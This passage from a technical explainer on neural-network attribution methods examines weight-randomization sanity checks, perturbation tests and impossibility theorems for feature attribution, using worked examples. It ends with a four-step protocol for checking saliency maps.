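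Comparing two prompts causes a different problem, because RelP multiplies the frozen slope by the difference in activation between the prompts but takes the gates from only one of them. Suppose the input to a GELU is −1 on the prompt we want to explain and 1 on the other. Switching to the other prompt raises the unit's output by 1. The frozen slope predicts a rise of 0.32, which is better than the fall of 0.17 predicted by the true derivative but still much too small. DeepLIFT's secant slope would be exact for this unit because it uses both values.

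The half rule also depends on how the program groups its multiplications. At (1, 1, 1), the product (x1·x2)·x3 gives scores of (¼, ¼, ½), while x1·(x2·x3) gives (½, ¼, ¼). Both programs compute the same function, so the half rule, like DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, lacks implementation invariance.

In real models, a high score doesn't guarantee the predicted effect. Arora and colleagues traced how a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 of them into six groups by apparent role. Rescaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted those roles, but rescaling the sixth, which seemed to represent the idea of a state, left the top answer unchanged.

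Tan and colleagues also had mixed results when they used AttnLRP to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to one that would have put it back on a correct path. The scores were informative for only some failures. The method also needs a clear pair of tokens to compare, which they found for only 17 to 41 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark.

Ernst and colleagues found that a frozen-gate gradient can get even the sign of a neuron's effect wrong. They used the gradient to choose the 16 neurons in the attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B that should most increase the logit of the correct French translation of an English word. They then changed the activations of a random sample of these neurons in the original model and averaged the results over 100 prompts. Some of the neurons lowered the correct logit. The effects of others were not proportional to the size of the change, and when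 two neurons were changed together, the best size of change could differ between them.

No single linear function can represent these curves and interactions. Ernst and colleagues therefore use the frozen gradient only to choose a starting set of neurons. They then adjust the set and the strength of each change step by step, re-estimating the effects with the earlier changes in place.

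## Which tests show that a map depends on the model, and why do they disagree?

Ernst and colleagues could check a neuron's score by changing the neuron and watching the output. Researchers use two similar tests for attribution maps of images. In the first, they randomize the network's weights and see whether the map changes. In the second, they damage parts of the image and see whether the output falls most when they damage the highest-scoring parts. Guided backpropagation and many LRP rules tend to do badly on the first test and well on the second, while the plain gradient tends to do the opposite.

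### Randomizing the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map can't help debug a network if it stays the same when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Their main procedure randomizes the layer that produces the logits, then works down to the first layer, adding one layer at a time and computing a new map of the same image at each stage. A second version randomizes only one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained. They applied both to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and to small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

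They compared each new map with the original using the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs. For ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index and a measure that compares the directions of edges in the two maps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps did not, even when every layer was random. In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues show guided backpropagation maps of an X-ray from a network that estimates the age of a child's bones and from the same network with random weights. The two maps are almost indistinguishable.

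Part of this result was an error. When Sixt and colleagues repeated the test, they got different guided maps and confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the maps identical once the randomization reached the early layers. In their own runs, the guided map still did not change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. So guided backpropagation barely depends on the late layers but does depend on earlier ones, which agrees with what Nie and colleagues found in partly trained networks. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison.

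For Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. The signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized. In the example network, for example, suppose that randomization makes the weights from a and b to the first output both −1 instead of 1. At (3, 1), Gradient×Input then changes from (6, −1) to (−6, 1), so both scores change sign but keep their absolute values.

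The bird's outline comes from the multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of a gradient, and the structure of the image still dominated the product. This was especially true on MNIST, where the background is zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication makes maps for different weights look alike. They add that the conclusions about image classifiers don't carry over directly to text classifiers.

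In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomizing the weights, then trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. These networks had learned nothing that generalizes, but their guided maps still had positive scores across most of each digit.

### Noise passes easily

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test favours noisy maps. (Several of them also worked on the original LRP paper, so they have a stake in the matter.) For a patch of two maps A and B, the structural similarity index is

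(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are uncorrelated, the second factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Adebayo and colleagues had measured this themselves when calibrating the index: a gradient map and a map of Gaussian noise had an average similarity of 0.0003.

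Noise can also hide a part of the map that hasn't changed. Suppose the maps before and after randomization contain the same pattern, with variance 1, and each has independent noise with variance 9. The covariance is 1 and each variance is 10, so the second factor is about 2/20, or 0.1. The index therefore rates the maps as almost unrelated, even though the pattern is identical.

Gradients of deep ReLU networks have statistics that resemble noise, so their graininess may explain some of their success on this test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the case against the z+ rule, because the theorem about products of non-negative matrices doesn't use a similarity index.

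### Some of the map should survive

The standard procedure randomizes layers from the output backward, so the early layers stay intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, later layers can't either. Suppose we add a third input to the example network and connect it to neither a nor b. It has no effect whatever weights we put at the output, so a correct map gives it zero before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues saw something similar in VGG-16 when they randomized everything above the twelfth layer. The surface of a lake and a stretch of grass had little relevance both before and after.

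Regions with large activations also usually still matter most to the randomized network. Suppose that random weights connect two equally sized groups of units in the last intact layer to a unit above, and that one group's activations are at least ten times as large as the other's. A theorem in the paper implies that, when the total contribution of the group with larger activations is positive, the other group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3 percent of the time.

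Skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, preserve even more of it when that layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34 and found that the LRP map barely changed. The relevance that went through the randomized weights changed a lot, but most of the total relevance went through the skip connection. The network's logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a completely different map would have been wrong.

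These arguments explain why the similarity shouldn't fall to zero, but not why it should stay near 1 when all the fully connected layers are random. Random weights have random signs, so a region with large activations may now count against the class it used to support. A map of the region's true effects should reflect that change, and only a map that discards the signs can be unaffected by it.

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomizes the whole network at once and, instead of measuring similarity, checks whether the map's complexity, measured by entropy, increases. Randomizing the whole network also leaves no intact early layers to preserve the map.

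### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a different problem in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The training task determines both the network and the test images, so it is a statistical confounder. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and correct maps for the two could look alike. Similarly, the labelled object in an ImageNet image is usually alone and near the centre.

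One set of tests used tasks in which a trained network had to ignore part of what a random network responds to. In the first task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to detect which ones. In the second, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In the third, each image showed two small photographs side by side. One came from a group of classes such as espresso and banana, and the other from a group such as baboon and payphone. The label was always the class from the first group.

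Guided backpropagation now passed the randomization test, as did the gradient. For a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but both objects when applied to a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation.

The evidence consists of example pictures, and it answers only part of the original complaint. The pictures compare a trained network with one whose layers are all random or, for the photographs, all trained on something else. They show that guided maps depend on the learned features, which is also consistent with the corrected results of the original test. A network that never has to choose "baboon" can learn to suppress baboons in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation would reflect that. The pictures don't show whether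 the guided map would change if the same features led to a different class.

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* compared VGG-16's maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes. Their correlation was 0.99 under guided backpropagation and 0.44 under the plain gradient. RectGrad also scored 0.99, but a modified version that lets large negative signals through scored 0.72. In photographs with several kinds of object, the brightest point of the map fell on the right kind 59.5 percent of the time with the modification, up from 51.2 percent without it.

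### Damaging the image

Perturbation tests keep the network as it is and change the image. They divide the image into patches, rank the patches by their total score, and remove or blur them in order while recording the output. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly when the highest-scoring patches go first and slowly when they go last. A common summary is the area between the output curves for these two orders.

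Binder and colleagues tested attribution methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest attribution scores in each image, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did clearly better on this test than the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, although those three had done better on the randomization test.

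The main weakness of tests that remove patches is that the altered photograph is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls when a black square covers a dog's head, the cause may be the missing head or the square itself. Blurring keeps the colours and avoids hard edges, but it removes texture, which some classifiers rely on heavily. No way of removing a patch is neutral, and the ranking of attribution methods can change with the way chosen, as it did for the spiking networks of Sotero and colleagues.

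Remove-and-retrain, a test from Hooker and colleagues, tries to avoid evaluating a network on damaged images unlike those it was trained on. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. A large drop in accuracy indicates that the removed pixels were informative. But the new classifiers are not the network we wanted to explain, and they can learn to use the remaining pixels even if the original network never did. Sixt and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly in Hooker and colleagues' results, worse than a random ranking, so this test doesn't separate rules that ignore the late layers from rules that don't.

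### The conflict on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri applied a perturbation test and a class test to the same network. For the perturbation test, they blurred 16 × 16 pixel patches in 200 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. For the class test, they used another 50 to compare the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. They also measured how much of each map fell on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs.

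| Rule on VGG-16 | Perturbation score (higher is better) | Share of the map on the animal | Correlation between maps for the top two classes | Share of the output left to the biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, or Gradient×Input | 0.053 | 74% | 0.76 | 92% |
| z+ rule | 0.431 | 82% | 1.00 | 16% |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = 1 and the fallback | 0.431 | 86% | 1.00 | 32% |
| αβ rule with weights set by each unit's activity | 0.419 | 79% | 1.00 | 10% |
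| Sinkhorn propagation, positive contributions only | 0.329 | 64% | 1.00 | 9% |
| Sinkhorn propagation with negative contributions | 0.427 | 82% | 1.00 | 40% |
| Random map | −0.001 | 58% | – | – |

(Sinkhorn propagation is a new rule from the same paper. It looks for the conserved flow of relevance that is closest to the forward contributions of the whole network, instead of dividing relevance one unit at a time.)

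The two tests rank Gradient×Input and the z+ rule in opposite orders.

Gradient×Input does badly on the perturbation test partly because the test adds up the scores in each patch. Half of its map is negative, and the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so the scores largely cancel within a patch. A patch with scores of 5, −5, 4 and −4 adds up to zero and ranks below a patch with four scores of 0.1, although the output is far more sensitive to the pixels in the first patch. The test also measures the effect of blurring, whereas Gradient×Input estimates the effect of setting each pixel to zero. Estimating the effect of a blur from the gradient requires multiplying the gradient by the change that the blur makes to each pixel.

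The z+ rule may succeed simply because its maps cover the main object. Any map that does this will rank the object's patches first, and blurring those patches will hurt the classification. Gibaru and Nyiri note that their score rewards such maps. A program that outlined the object without running VGG-16 could probably score well too.

If we use the z+ map for the second-highest class to rank the patches for the highest class, the score should hardly change, because the two maps rank the pixels almost identically. A score of 0.43 therefore can't be evidence that the map explains why the network chose this class over the next one. It is still good evidence that the highlighted region matters to the classifier, which is all that some users want to know.

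The class test has the opposite weakness. Two maps can differ because they contain different evidence or different noise, and a correlation of 0.76 doesn't distinguish between the two causes. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation* warns that even the plain gradient looks much the same for different classes in many images.

### What no backward rule can guarantee

Even a method that passes all these tests may not give users the information they want. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to infer from a feature's score how the model behaves when that feature changes by up to some distance δ, for example whether the output rises or falls.

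Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, or minus its average output over the baselines if there are several. Linearity means that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both.

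A function of one feature is enough to see the problem. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and compare

f(x) = ReLU(x)
g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 2 in both cases. But at x = 2, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1, so the score doesn't show whether raising x would increase or decrease the output. Functions that match near the input can also get different scores. ReLU(x − 1) + 1 equals f for every x above 1, but its score is 1 because its output at the baseline is 1 instead of 0.

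The general result requires three conditions. First, the feature must be able to take any value in some interval that extends more than δ on both sides of its current value. Second, the baseline must have a positive probability of falling inside that interval but more than δ from the current value. Third, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the same local behaviour with many different piecewise linear continuations further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this third condition.

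Bilodeau and colleagues then evaluate any rule for interpreting the scores by its probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour and its probability of correctly recognising the second. Each probability is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "rising" with probability p has probabilities p and 1 − p of being correct, which sum to 1. Under the three conditions, no rule for interpreting complete and linear scores can do better than such guessing.

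This is a worst-case result, and knowledge about how a model was trained might rule out the troublesome functions. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods could fail on average across eight standard datasets of tables and images. Integrated Gradients satisfies both requirements, and the theorem limits what we can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is a different claim. A score of 2 for g still correctly describes the change from baseline to input.

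*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another limit, for much simpler functions. When a function has even one group of correlated features, scores for individual features cannot represent it correctly. Scoring whole groups of features avoids this problem.

The theorem does not apply to the gradient for very small changes, because the gradient differs between f and g. The gradient provides no guarantee about changes large enough to close a gate, as the example network showed.

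Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. This often takes little compute when the question is about one feature, and it needs no backward rule.

### A short protocol

Someone who wants to rely on a map from an altered backward pass can check it in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Vary the class.** Compute the map for the chosen class, the runner-up and a class with a low score, and compare them with their signs intact. If they are nearly identical, the map can at best show which region the network responds to.
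2. **Randomize the weights.** Start with the last layer alone, then continue downwards. Check that the logits really change at each step, since a map has no reason to change if they don't. Use the result as a yes or no answer.
3. **Perturb the input.** Use at least two kinds of removal, such as blurring and a uniform colour. Score a random map, a plain outline of the object and the map for another class in the same way. The method's own map should beat all three before anyone treats its score as support for an explanation of the class.
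4. **Compare with the unmodified gradient.** Where the two disagree about the sign of a feature's effect, change that feature slightly in each direction and run the network. Away from a kink, the gradient will predict the result if the change is small enough. If the altered rule is meant to describe a larger change, such as removing the feature, make that change too and see whether its score predicts the result any better.
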